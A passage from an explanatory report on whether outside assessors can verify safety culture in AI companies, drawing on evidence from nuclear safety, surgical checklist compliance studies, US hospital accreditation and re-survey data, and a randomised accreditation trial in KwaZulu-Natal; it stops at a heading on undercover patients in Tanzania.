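# Can outside assessors verify safety practice inside AI companies?

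## The claim that safety culture cannot be verified from outside

An external assessment is any examination of an organisation by people it does not employ. Factory inspectors, financial auditors and the private bodies that accredit hospitals all carry them out. Accreditation is a periodic review against written standards, ending in a pass or a fail. In some hazardous industries, assessors also examine a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have recently begun to admit embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months with access to its systems and staff.

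People who doubt that outside assessment will make AI safer often argue that safety depends on an organisation's safety culture, which nobody can verify from outside, so inspection yields only paperwork. The strong form of this objection is that no outsider can know an organisation's safety culture, whatever access the organisation grants. The weak form is that an outsider might be able to know it, but assessments as people usually run them do not reveal it. The weak form is a reason to improve assessments, while the strong form is a reason to spend the money on something else.

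### Culture, climate and practice

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident but left its meaning open. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that nuclear safety issues get top priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA later widened the wording to cover protection and safety in general, as ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) records. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, lists several other definitions, including "the way we do things around here", and concludes that no universal definition exists.

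For judging assessments, safety culture can be defined more simply as the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with speed, cost or convenience. The definition specifies conflict because almost any organisation looks careful when being careful requires no trade-off.

Safety climate is narrower, covering what staff say about safety at their workplace at a given time, and researchers usually measure it by survey. Internal safety practice is what people in an organisation do about safety, whatever its documents state. Treating a survey score as a measure of safety culture is risky, as a Norwegian case shows. In *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, Rolfsen (2017) reported that questionnaires and interviews gave different results in the national rail administration's 2010 assessment of its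 safety culture, and proposed that questionnaires alone are not enough.

### The strong form

The best argument for the strong form is that culture is tacit. The website *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes Edgar Schein, a theorist of organisational culture, who held that the important elements of a culture are basic assumptions beneath visible behaviour and official values. People rarely state these assumptions because they rarely notice holding them. Caroline Pike, who advises on safety culture at the IAEA, told World Nuclear News, in *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*, that culture "often affects our behaviour unconsciously". If so, an assessor will learn little by asking staff about it. Watching them may not help much either, since people take more care when an inspector is in the room. A visitor will also probably miss the rare moments that would settle the question, such as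 when a launch date conflicts with an unfinished test.

Most of this is true, but the conclusion does not follow. Values that affect people's decisions can be detected in their behaviour. A value that never affected a decision would be undetectable, but nobody would have a reason to look for it. The IAEA's panel took roughly this position in 1991, accepting that attitudes are intangible but arguing that they produce "tangible manifestations" which can serve as a test. Its examples include whether staff follow procedures when a quicker method is available, how many work orders are pending, and how long safety systems stay out of service. The panel also called it good practice to bring in outside experts. An outsider can follow Schein's own advice, which is to find where behaviour conflicts with professed values and then ask what is driving the behaviour. An assessor who was not there when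 a deadline conflicted with a test last year can still read the messages people sent about it, if the company kept them and hands them over.

The panel's list of indicators reflects its members' shared expert opinion, which is weaker evidence that the indicators work than a comparison with accident records would be.

### Structure, process and outcome

The largest body of evidence on external assessment comes from hospitals, as does a useful way of sorting what assessors measure. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005), the physician Avedis Donabedian distinguished structure, process and outcome. *Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong*, an article on quality in epidemiology, defines structure as the conditions under which staff provide care, such as buildings, equipment and staffing; process as the activities of care, including diagnosis and treatment; and outcomes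 as the resulting changes in patients. According to the systematic review *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?*, Donabedian thought of the three as a chain in which good structure should promote good process, and good process should produce better outcomes. An assessor who checks only structure is therefore assuming that good process and better outcomes follow from it.

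The Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization introduced in 2008, shows how a link can fail. The structure is the checklist's inclusion in a hospital's record system. The process is the surgical team going through the items together before, during and after the operation. The outcome is whether fewer patients die or suffer complications. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared the records of 45 gynaecological operations in one Copenhagen operating theatre with video and sound recordings of the same operations. The records showed that staff completed an average of 89% of the local checklist's 28 items, while the recordings showed 47%.

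Part of that gap may come from strict counting. An item counted only if somebody said it aloud at the right stage, so a nurse who silently checked for allergies would get no credit. But strict counting does not explain the whole gap. In nine operations, a fifth of the total, the team skipped the entire closing stage, while the records showed that stage as done 93% of the time.

The study also addresses the worry that staff behave better when watched. Everyone in the theatre had consented in writing to the filming, and they still left out about half the items. If the camera made them more careful, ordinary practice was worse than 47% and the true gap was wider. The study shows that measuring practice directly can expose problems that records don't show. However, the three researchers who rated the videos worked at the hospital, so it remains unclear whether a hospital would let an outsider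 do the same.

### Why the documents drift from the work

The weak form of this claim starts from the fact that a company can write an admirable safety policy in an afternoon. The IAEA's panel expected everyone who read its account of a good safety culture to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added detailed questions.

Decoupling is the separation of an organisation's formal documents from its daily work. In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made it one of his main criticisms of the spread of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s. He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems are supposed to control, so the organisation can satisfy them with records while the work carries on as before. He also described the opposite failure, in which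 the audit does reach the work but distorts it, because people start working towards whatever the auditor measures.

Power wrote in The Independent in the 1990s that audits, "and often very demanding ones", are needed, and that without strict external oversight there are strong tendencies towards fraud and waste. Critics of auditing sometimes cite him as if he had shown that audits are worthless, but his complaint was that a narrow idea of audit had pushed out other kinds of accountability. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) held that auditing does not inherently subvert an organisation's values and may enhance them.

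*Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (Facey, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports direct observation of decoupling between recorded and actual practice. Observers spent 185 hours watching 51 operations at a large teaching hospital in Ontario, where hospitals had to report how often surgical teams performed the checklist. Nobody audited the reported figures at the time. The observers saw nurses tick every box on the compliance form before the steps had taken place, in one case before the patient was asleep. The nurses agreed among themselves that teams never held the closing debrief, but they always ticked the debrief boxes.

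The reasons were mundane. The hospital wanted 100% of charts completed, and an empty box could come back weeks later as an error, often to a nurse who had not been present for that step. Some nurses believed that the software would not let them finish a chart without answering yes. Anyone who assessed the hospital from its reports would have learned nothing about the checklist, as the weak form of the claim predicts. The strong form fits the case less well, since people from outside the surgical teams found out by standing in the room and asking. Unlike most inspectors, though, they could promise anonymity to the staff and the hospital.

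Assessors can survey staff instead of relying on documents, but survey results can also mislead. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) describes a 2013 survey of a Dutch air force helicopter squadron, conducted a few weeks before one of its helicopters struck a light post while taxiing. Of the squadron's 76 staff, 31 replied. For each of 28 items, they chose which of five descriptions best fitted their workplace, without knowing which level of maturity each description represented. The squadron scored as very mature in balancing safety against the mission and in handling rule-breaking. The accident investigators, who worked separately, named those same two areas as causes.

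The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. The study covers one accident, the researchers themselves matched the investigators' findings to the survey items, and they made no comparison with squadrons that scored well and had no accident. Antonsen, in *Assessing safety culture*, compared a 2003 survey on the Norwegian oil and gas platform Snorre Alpha with two investigations of a very serious incident there in 2004. The Dutch researchers report that he too found a contradiction between the survey and the investigations. Both cases came to notice because something went wrong afterwards. They show that an organisation can score well despite serious weaknesses, but not that good scores make accidents more likely. The Dutch paper's literature review cites earlier research that found a link between safety climate and minor injuries at work.

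On one item, 32% of the squadron's respondents indicated that crews broke rules for operational advantage as well as for safety. The assessment relied on the most common answer to each item, so this warning from a minority had little influence on the result.

### Detection, effect and disclosure

The question "Do assessments work?" combines three questions that can have different answers. The detection question is whether the assessor's findings match actual practice. The effect question is whether being assessed changes practice and outcomes, or only documents. The disclosure question is whether people outside the company learn what the assessor learned.

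An outside assessor can detect a problem without changing the company's practice or informing the public. Suppose an AI developer's policy requires two weeks of safety testing before staff may use a new model, and the signed forms show two weeks for all ten of last year's models. An assessor compares the forms with the computer logs and finds that testing lasted only three days for seven of the models. The company thanks the assessor and redesigns the form, but tests the next model for three days as well. The contract allows only the board to read the findings, so the public learns only that an assessment took place.

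Suppose instead that the company had hired a less thorough assessor, who believed the forms and published a clean report. Detection would have failed, and disclosure would have succeeded but been useless, because the findings passed on to the public were false. Even so, the managers may have worried enough about the visit to hire more testers beforehand. If testing then really did take two weeks, the assessment would have improved safety even though it was done badly.

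In real cases too, assessors can detect a problem without the public learning where it is or the organisation fixing it. Researchers detected the pre-ticked forms at the Ontario hospital, but patients cannot tell which hospital it was, and the figure outsiders received under the official reporting requirement did not reflect practice. The Norwegian rail administration put significant effort into corrective measures after its 2010 assessment, but Rolfsen concluded from the 2011 follow-up study that those measures had much the same organisational shortcomings they were meant to fix. This suggests that the assessment had little effect, even though the organisation took its findings seriously.

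In a preprint on building a culture of safety for AI, David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, argues that the effect of safety measures depends on culture. Audits and standards can help people who care about safety achieve it, but where people do not care, most safety measures turn into box-ticking, as when fraudulent companies pass audits or carmakers cheat on emissions tests. He thinks AI companies start from a bad position, partly because people in the field disagree about what the risks are. The worst harms are rare or lie in the future, and they tend to fall on people other than those responsible, so daily work does not teach caution as it can when workers are exposed to the hazard themselves. The field's habits also come from academia and from start-ups that want to move fast.

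If Manheim is right, audits help least at the companies that need them most. His one exception is that an audit might make a company's lack of safety common knowledge. That benefit depends on disclosure, and could occur even if the company's staff never change. The Ontario hospital complicates the rest of his account. The nurses there knew they were breaking their profession's standards, and some resented it, but they ticked boxes because the form, the target and the surgeons' authority left them little choice. Box-ticking can therefore result from a badly designed reporting system as well as from indifference, and the reporting system is probably easier to fix.

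Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of the opposing view in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing AI developers. They want auditors to interview staff, see non-public records and periodically assess safety culture along with governance. They share some of the sceptics' worries, and warn that auditing could decline into a "checkbox exercise". An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest of their four levels of assurance, and they judge that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Several of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they had some reason to be more optimistic.

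## Hospital accreditation in the United States

Hospitals are a good test of the sceptics' claim because researchers can compare what inspectors concluded with how many patients died. For many years the US government also sent a second team of inspectors into a sample of hospitals to find out what the first team had missed.

Most American hospital inspection exists because of Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Medicare pays only hospitals that meet federal health and safety rules. A hospital can show that it meets them by having its state government inspect it or by hiring a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), 82% of participating hospitals took the private route in 2021. The Joint Commission accredited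 more than four-fifths of those hospitals.

### How a survey works

Accreditors call an inspection a survey. The US health department's Office of Inspector General sent staff to watch seven Joint Commission surveys for *The External Review of Hospital Quality* (1999). The surveyors were experienced nurses, physicians and administrators. They stayed for two to five days, depending on the size of the hospital, and hurried through dozens of back-to-back sessions that usually lasted 45 to 60 minutes. They read fire drill logs, looked for expired medicines and reviewed how staff recorded drug allergies. Sometimes they compared documents with practice. One nurse surveyor read the minutes of a hospital's ethics committee, then asked nurses on the wards about the latest cases they had referred to it.

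More often, surveyors accepted what the hospital gave them. Hospitals chose most of the patient records that surveyors read. One surveyor noticed that staff had not pulled certain files he had requested, but he did not insist on seeing them. Another, at a hospital with more than 500 active medical staff, checked the credentials of three practitioners and found that one, a podiatrist, was performing surgery without the hospital's authorisation. He opened no more files, although one problem in a sample of three is a strong reason to check more.

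In 1999, hospitals knew survey dates in advance, but routine surveys are now supposed to be unannounced. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services expects accreditors to observe patient care and to review the building, emergency plans, medical records and staff qualifications. Accreditation lasts up to three years.

In principle, failing a survey can ruin a hospital financially. The most serious finding is a condition-level deficiency, which means the hospital does not comply with an entire Medicare condition, such as the one on its physical environment. An accreditor that finds one on a first survey must refuse accreditation until the hospital has corrected the problem and gone through a second survey. If state inspectors find one at an accredited hospital, CMS puts the hospital under state supervision, and the hospital loses its Medicare income if it does not fix the problem in time.

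Few hospitals fail accreditation. In fiscal year 2021, the Joint Commission reported four denials and 913 hospital surveys, while DNV, a smaller accreditor, reported 13 denials and 167 surveys. These figures do not show which accreditor was more accurate, since DNV may have visited worse hospitals, and first surveys made up more of its work. But CMS suspects that accreditors overall deny too few hospitals. CMS staff reviewed survey reports and found cases in which an accreditor had rated a problem as less serious than its own surveyors' notes warranted.

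### Accredited hospitals against state-inspected ones

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) is the largest comparison of patient outcomes. It covered 4,400 hospitals, of which private bodies had accredited 3,337 and state agencies had inspected the other 1,063. The main data were 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014, for 15 common medical conditions and six common operations. The study compared deaths within 30 days of admission, readmissions within 30 days of discharge, and patients' ratings of their stay from a national survey.

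| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant, and the ratings favoured the state-inspected hospitals. The difference in medical deaths had a P value of 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers had set a stricter threshold of 0.0125 in advance to reduce the risk of a chance finding across their four main comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for that difference was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. A true gap of 0.4 points would mean one extra death for every 250 medical admissions. The study neither establishes nor rules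 out such a gap. Hospitals that used the Joint Commission did no better on deaths or readmissions than those that used other accreditors.

The study compares state and private inspectors, both of whom check hospitals against Medicare's rules. State agencies had inspected every hospital in the comparison group, and according to Lam and colleagues, a hospital that chooses state inspection can expect an unannounced visit every year. The Joint Commission, a private inspector, visits every 18 to 36 months. The results suggest that hiring the private inspector brings patients little or no extra benefit. They do not show that inspection does nothing, because Medicare does not pay hospitals that nobody inspects, and its data therefore cannot show what would happen to them.

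The Joint Commission disputed the findings, as Becker's ASC Review reported in *The Joint Commission responds to study casting doubt on accreditation benefits*. One of its objections was that the two groups of hospitals differ greatly in size. State-inspected hospitals were indeed more often small, rural and without an intensive care unit, and they made up 24% of the hospitals but only 4% of the admissions.

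To address this, Lam and colleagues adjusted for hospitals' size, location and teaching status and for patients' recorded illnesses, and compared hospitals within the same region. But these adjustments are less reliable because the sample contains few large state-inspected hospitals to compare with the large accredited ones.

The direction of any remaining bias is also unclear. Ashish Jha, who co-wrote the study, said in remarks reprinted by Advisory Board (2018) that large, wealthy hospitals are more likely to use the Joint Commission and that people expect them to have better outcomes. The study would make accreditation look more effective than it is if that advantage survived the adjustment, but less effective if large hospitals admit sicker patients in ways that Medicare's records miss.

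Another defence of accreditation is the number of favourable studies. Pellegrini (2019), in a column published by the American College of Surgeons, reported that 135 of 170 published articles with a statistical analysis favoured accreditation or certification, while only four were negative. Counting articles is a weak method because it gives a small study of record-keeping the same weight as a study of four million admissions, and because journals publish positive results more readily. Pellegrini also argued that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve.

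Judging accreditation by care processes is reasonable, but it can become circular. Lam and colleagues noted that much of the earlier evidence concerned processes that the Joint Commission itself emphasises and assesses. For example, *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) compared hospitals on 16 publicly reported measures of care for common diseases, and most of the team worked for the Joint Commission. Accredited hospitals did better on most of the measures. This is evidence that accredited hospitals are more likely to do what accreditors ask for. In Donabedian's terms it concerns process, and Lam and colleagues could not find the further link to fewer deaths.

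### What happens while the surveyors are in the building

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted during the week of an unannounced Joint Commission survey with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. Comparing each hospital with itself avoided the problem of differences between hospitals.

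Of the patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. Adjusting for differences between patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death for every 830 admissions. The gap was larger at major teaching hospitals, where 5.93% died in survey weeks and 6.41% in other weeks.

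The most obvious explanation for the lower mortality in survey weeks is that inspection improves care while it lasts, and the study's design supports this fairly well. A hospital's wealth, size and location cannot explain the difference, because they do not change from one week to the next. Hospitals admitted about as many patients in survey weeks as in other weeks, and the patients were similar, so hospitals do not seem to have turned difficult cases away. Mortality also rose again after the surveyors left, as one would expect if staff had made a temporary effort.

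There is much less evidence on how the improvement happened. The researchers also tracked several specific harms, including a common hospital infection and deaths after cardiac arrest, and none changed significantly. Staff may have been more attentive or less distracted, but the data cannot confirm this. The lower end of the confidence interval for the improvement is also close to zero.

Another possible explanation is that hospitals influenced when surveys took place. In *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a new federal regulation, CMS criticizes some accreditors for letting hospitals name blackout dates on which no survey would take place. If hospitals used these to keep surveyors away during their worst weeks, survey weeks would look safer even if nobody worked any differently. Patients were similar in survey weeks and other weeks, which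 is evidence against this explanation, but hospitals could still have blocked out weeks when, say, half their senior doctors were away at a conference.

If the first reading is correct, surveyors see slightly better care than hospitals normally provide. Mortality is a blunt measure of the difference, since staff could wash their hands twice as often for a few days without much visible effect on deaths. The gap between what surveyors see and what normally happens could therefore be much wider than the 0.12-point difference in mortality suggests.

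CMS is also concerned that advance warning lets hospitals prepare for a visit, for example by painting, clearing obstructed corridors, calling staff in from leave and reviewing medical records. Some accreditors have given hospitals up to an hour's notice. Others return in the same month of every cycle, or reveal that a visit is coming by contacting the hospital about a payment shortly beforehand.

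When CMS proposed to forbid all advance notice, some defenders of hospitals objected for reasons that are hard to reconcile. One commenter wanted 24 hours' notice and argued that hospitals could not change the result in that time. Another wanted to keep notice and blackout dates because they gave hospitals crucial time to prepare.

Predictable timing may also have led the mortality study to underestimate the effect of inspection. Hospital staff who expect surveyors some time in the spring may already be taking more care in the weeks before the visit. Barnett and colleagues would then have compared inspection weeks with some weeks in which care was already better than usual.

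Accreditation surveys seem to change what hospital staff do, and may save lives, but the measured change faded within weeks. An assessor may therefore learn more from staffing rotas and equipment logs from before the visit than from watching staff during it.

Some preparation outlasts the visit. In the 1990s the Joint Commission made the use of patient restraints a priority, and its surveyors found problems with restraints at 55% of the hospitals they visited between June 1995 and May 1997. The Office of Inspector General reported that hospitals knew of this focus and responded with projects to reduce restraint use. Its report gives no figures for how far restraint use fell.

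### What surveyors miss

In the 1990s the Joint Commission placed hospitals in one of five accreditation levels. The Office of Inspector General found that 99% of the hospitals surveyed between May 1995 and June 1998 fell into two of them. Patients could therefore learn very little from the levels when choosing between hospitals. Hospitals still competed hard for the top level, called accreditation with commendation, and hung banners outside to advertise it.

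The inspector general's staff doubted that the hospitals were all about equally good. They described a hospital that received accreditation with commendation in the spring of 1996. A patient died unexpectedly there that autumn, and more unexpected deaths followed in the spring of 1997. State inspectors then spent three weeks there and found systemic problems in the hospital's quality assurance and medical staffing.

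The staff doubted the surveys in general because the ones they watched were too rushed and too friendly to uncover poor care. A single bad case is weaker evidence, since any inspector will sometimes miss something. A surveyor was more likely to notice an outdated drug than a pattern of giving patients the wrong drug. Some hospitals also tried to argue findings away. If a surveyor found a fault in one record, the hospital would produce more records so that the fault made up a smaller share of the total.

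Federal re-surveys directly test how much accreditors miss. Until 2020, CMS picked a sample of accredited hospitals and sent state inspectors to each within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. The inspectors did not know what the accreditor had found. CMS then compared the two sets of findings and published a disparity rate.

The regulation defines this as the percentage of all sampled re-surveys in which state inspectors found that the hospital violated at least one Medicare condition and the accreditor had cited no comparable condition-level deficiency. A re-survey counts only if it is reasonable to conclude that the problem already existed when the accreditor visited.

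The latest figures were published in August 2025 but describe much older inspections. For all hospital accreditors together, CMS reports a disparity rate of 42% in fiscal year 2019 and 45% in the first five months of fiscal year 2020, before the pandemic stopped the programme. CMS carried out no re-surveys in fiscal year 2021.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined an earlier set of re-surveys in 2004. The table below covers only the Joint Commission. The disparity rate for the earliest period and the figures in the final column were calculated from the published counts.

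| Period | Re-surveys | State found a serious deficiency | Joint Commission missed it | Disparity rate | Share of deficient hospitals missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2000–2002 (GAO) | 500 | 157 | 123 | 25% | 78% |
| Fiscal 2019 (CMS) | 88 | 43 | 37 | 42% | 86% |
| Part of fiscal 2020 (CMS) | 26 | 11 | 10 | 38% | 91% |

The last column matters most for judging whether accreditors detect serious deficiencies, and a low disparity rate can hide a poor result there. The rate divides the misses by all re-surveys, including those of hospitals with nothing seriously wrong, so an accreditor can have a low rate merely because serious deficiencies are rare in its field. Home health agencies, which send nurses and carers to patients' homes, had a disparity rate of only 8% in fiscal year 2019, but accreditors had missed serious deficiencies at seven of the eight agencies where state inspectors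 found them.

These numbers have several limitations. A hospital can deteriorate within 60 days of a survey. State inspectors also make mistakes, and the disparity rate does not count problems that an accreditor found and the state missed. CMS re-surveyed only about 3% of accredited hospitals in 2019. It also cautions that a high disparity rate does not necessarily mean an accreditor did poor work.

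Many of the missed deficiencies also concerned the building, including fire safety, rather than medical care. In fiscal year 2019, the Joint Commission's disparity rate was 31% for health and safety conditions and 23% for the physical environment, and some hospitals counted towards both. In the short 2020 sample, the rates were 8% and 35%.

These caveats weaken the evidence but don't overturn it. The 60-day gap is especially unlikely to explain the missed building defects, because a fire wall that fails inspection in May was probably also defective in March. The caveats could explain away the 86% miss rate only if most serious deficiencies arose in the few weeks between the two visits, or if state inspectors regularly reported deficiencies that didn't exist.

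State inspectors, who are also outsiders, found serious problems in about half of the same hospitals. They may have missed other problems, but their findings count against both the accreditors and the strong form of the sceptics' claim. A general inability of outsiders to see inside a hospital cannot explain why the accreditors failed to detect these problems.

### What a pass is worth

A surveyor who misses many problems can still provide some information, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of hospitals have a serious deficiency, that surveyors miss 40% of those hospitals, and that they wrongly fail 5% of sound ones.

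Out of 1,000 hospitals, 200 have a serious deficiency, and 80 of those pass. The other 800 are sound, and 760 of those pass. So 840 hospitals pass in total, and 80 of them have a serious deficiency:

80 / (80 + 760) = 9.5%

Before the survey, a patient who knew nothing else about a hospital should have put the probability of a serious deficiency at 20%. A pass lowers that probability to about 9.5%, which is a useful reduction, but roughly one passing hospital in ten still has a serious deficiency. A fail is more informative. Surveyors fail 120 deficient hospitals and 40 sound ones, so 75% of the hospitals that fail have a serious deficiency.

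The value of a pass as evidence depends on how much more often sound hospitals pass than deficient ones. In the example, 95% of sound hospitals and 40% of deficient ones pass. If both rates were 95%, a pass would not help distinguish sound hospitals from deficient ones, no matter how long the surveyors stayed or how many standards they checked.

Data from the re-surveys can be used for a rough version of this calculation. In the sample that GAO examined, 31% of the hospitals had deficiencies, and the Joint Commission missed 78% of those hospitals. Nobody measured how often it wrongly faulted sound hospitals, so the 5% is still an assumption. With these figures, a pass lowers the probability that a hospital has a deficiency from 31% to about 27%. With the Joint Commission's fiscal 2019 figures, the probability falls from 49% to about 46%.

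This calculation assumes the state inspectors were always right, which probably makes the Joint Commission look worse than it was. It also counts a hospital as passing whenever the accreditor missed the deficiency that the state later found, even if the accreditor had raised other problems. But the assumed 5% has little influence on the result, because the pass is uninformative due to the high miss rate. Even if the Joint Commission never faulted a sound hospital, the GAO figure would be about 26%.

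The calculation concerns detection alone, and leaves out any repairs that managers make because a survey is coming.

### Fewer requirements and a new way to check accreditors

Two recent changes affect how well the system can detect problems. First, the Joint Commission cut the number of requirements in its hospital programme by about half from January 2026.

A shorter list of standards might give surveyors time to open a fourth file after finding a problem in the third. The surveyors whom the inspector general's staff followed in 1999 were working through more than 500 standards, and one of them described the survey of a 700-bed hospital as harried and rushed.

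The Joint Commission has rewritten its standards before, though. By 1996 it had eliminated 80% of the standards in its 1986 manual, and even one of its critics admired the new ones. The inspector general's staff did their study after that rewriting and still concluded that surveys were unlikely to reveal poor care. They criticised surveyors' packed schedules and the lack of probing, which a shorter manual does not automatically change.

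The second change is a government regulation, which CMS published in June 2026 and which takes effect in June 2027. It permanently ends the agency's re-surveys. Instead, observers will accompany accreditors' surveyors. A "process disparity rate" will replace the old measure. It is the percentage of Medicare conditions that the surveyors should have examined but did not. If they should have examined 100 conditions and the observers saw them examine 75, the rate is 25%.

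In a trial in 2018 and 2019, CMS observed accreditors during 30 surveys of hospitals and other facilities and learned things that a second inspection could not have revealed. Some accreditors kept to a strict timetable whatever they found. Some preferred yes-or-no questions to investigation, and surveyors sometimes accepted a spoken assurance without checking it against documents or their own observation. These habits closely resemble those the inspector general's staff had described 20 years earlier, and they partly explain the high miss rates.

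The agency also gave practical reasons for the change. Two full inspections within 60 days burden a hospital, and differences between them can have causes other than the quality of the accreditor's work. Most commenters on this part of the proposal wanted the re-surveys phased out or abandoned.

Despite its faults, the old measure provided an important check on whether accreditors had failed to report serious problems at hospitals. The new one checks only whether their surveyors covered the list of conditions, so a team could examine every condition, miss every problem and still get a perfect score. Power makes a similar complaint about audits that examine only systems of control.

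The observers may also see unusually careful work. During the pilot, accreditors knew in advance which surveys CMS would attend. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their best teams, and was reassured when it rarely saw the same surveyors twice. This suggests that the teams were not hand-picked, but the surveyors may still have worked differently because CMS was watching.

The new rule does more to increase disclosure, but mostly about accreditors rather than the hospitals they inspect. An accreditor that performs badly will have to submit a correction plan, which CMS will publish. Reports on individual hospitals remain largely secret because federal law forbids CMS to release accreditors' survey reports unless they relate to an enforcement action, with exceptions for home health agencies and hospices. CMS also proposed that accreditors send it every report automatically, but set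 the proposal aside while it worked out the technical details, so it will still receive many reports only when it asks for them.

The public can see whether a hospital is accredited, but even that can mislead. CMS (2026), summarizing the problems behind the new rule, noted that some facilities had kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them over quality and safety concerns. From June 2027, accreditors will have to withdraw accreditation in such cases.

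## Inspection of hospitals and clinics in other countries

American data cannot show how hospitals would fare without inspection. Countries that introduced it more recently offer a better test because some of their hospitals and clinics were still waiting for a first visit. In South Africa and Kenya, researchers chose at random which ones would wait. Random choice matters because hospitals that seek accreditation are often already larger and better staffed.

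### Accreditation in KwaZulu-Natal

In 1998 the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal hired the Council for Health Services Accreditation of Southern Africa (COHSASA), a private non-profit accreditor, to work with its public hospitals. *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Salmon, Heavens and colleagues, 2003) reports a randomised trial of the accreditation programme. The researchers randomly selected 20 of the province's 53 acute public hospitals, in two groups of ten balanced by size. One group joined the programme in 1998, and the other waited about two years.

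COHSASA staff first helped each hospital rate itself against about 6,000 criteria, covering areas from operating theatres to laundry. They then wrote a detailed report on the hospital's shortcomings and coached it on fixing them, which usually takes 18 months to two years. Finally, a team that had no part in the coaching, typically a doctor, a nurse and an administrator, inspected the hospital for about three days. If the three worked eight-hour days and split all 6,000 criteria between them, they would have about 43 seconds for each one, although some criteria did not apply to every hospital.

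Hospitals in the programme raised their average compliance from 48% to 78%, while the waiting hospitals stayed at 43%. On 424 criteria that COHSASA considered critical, compliance rose from 38% to 76% in the programme and from 37% to 38% in the waiting hospitals. These averages exclude one very large hospital that postponed its final inspection. The standards were demanding, and only one hospital received full accreditation before the study ended.

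COHSASA's own surveyors and contractors compiled these scores, and they almost certainly knew which hospitals were in the programme. Salmon and colleagues also sent their own research assistants to measure eight quality indicators, developed with South African and American experts. The assistants visited every hospital twice, about nine months apart. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

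| Indicator | Hospitals in the programme | Waiting hospitals | Difference in change | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' view of their hospital | 59.3 to 60.8 | 60.8 to 56.5 | +5.7 | 0.031 |
| Patient satisfaction | 86.9 to 91.5 | 87.0 to 90.1 | +1.5 | 0.484 |
| Explaining medicines to patients | 42.9 to 43.1 | 41.5 to 40.0 | +1.7 | 0.395 |
| Finding medical records | 85.4 to 77.5 | 79.4 to 68.4 | +3.1 | 0.492 |
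| Completeness of medical records | 47.1 to 49.1 | 48.6 to 44.9 | +5.7 | 0.114 |
| Completeness of surgical notes | 70.2 to 72.7 | 65.2 to 69.6 | −1.9 | 0.489 |
| Labelling of medicines on wards | 66.0 to 81.8 | 45.6 to 49.6 | +11.8 | 0.112 |
| Sanitation | 59.7 to 62.8 | 50.2 to 55.7 | −2.4 | 0.641 |

Only the nurses' view differed significantly between the groups, mostly because nurses in the waiting hospitals became more critical. That difference may be due to chance. If the programme had no effect and the eight tests were independent, the probability of at least one P value below 0.05 would be about 34% (1 − 0.95⁸).

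The two kinds of measurement could give very different results, as they did for infection control. COHSASA's average score for it in the programme hospitals rose from 45% to 88%. When the research assistants walked through the wards of those hospitals around the time of the final inspection, they found soap in 44% of them, compared with 42% on their first visit. Both findings can be correct, because COHSASA's standards required hospitals to set up systems, such as staff training and arrangements for controlling infection, and a hospital can do that without supplying its wards with soap. The hospitals were also short of money, so some managers may have written good procedures they could not afford to follow.

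However, the trial is weaker evidence against accreditation than it appears from the table. Salmon and colleagues had calculated that they needed only about three hospitals in each group to detect a rise of 25 points in COHSASA's score. With ten in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement in care, and the 12-point advantage in labelling medicines may be real. The research assistants also made their first visit about ten months after COHSASA's baseline survey of the programme hospitals. Those hospitals were already ahead on labelling and sanitation by then, perhaps because they had started to improve.

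In a commentary printed with the study, COHSASA's chief executive and two co-authors blamed the poor results on the timing and quality of the researchers' measurements. They had an obvious interest in saying so, though Salmon and colleagues partly agreed about the timing. But the hospital that won full accreditation showed no significant improvement in the indicators, and hospitals with a longer gap between the two visits did no better than the rest.

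The researchers had also planned to count newborn deaths and infections after surgery. They dropped both measures because too few hospitals operated regularly, many surgical records lacked the information, and some hospitals reported babies as transferred when their own records showed that they had died. The trial therefore cannot show whether accreditation saved lives.

### Undercover patients in Tanzania

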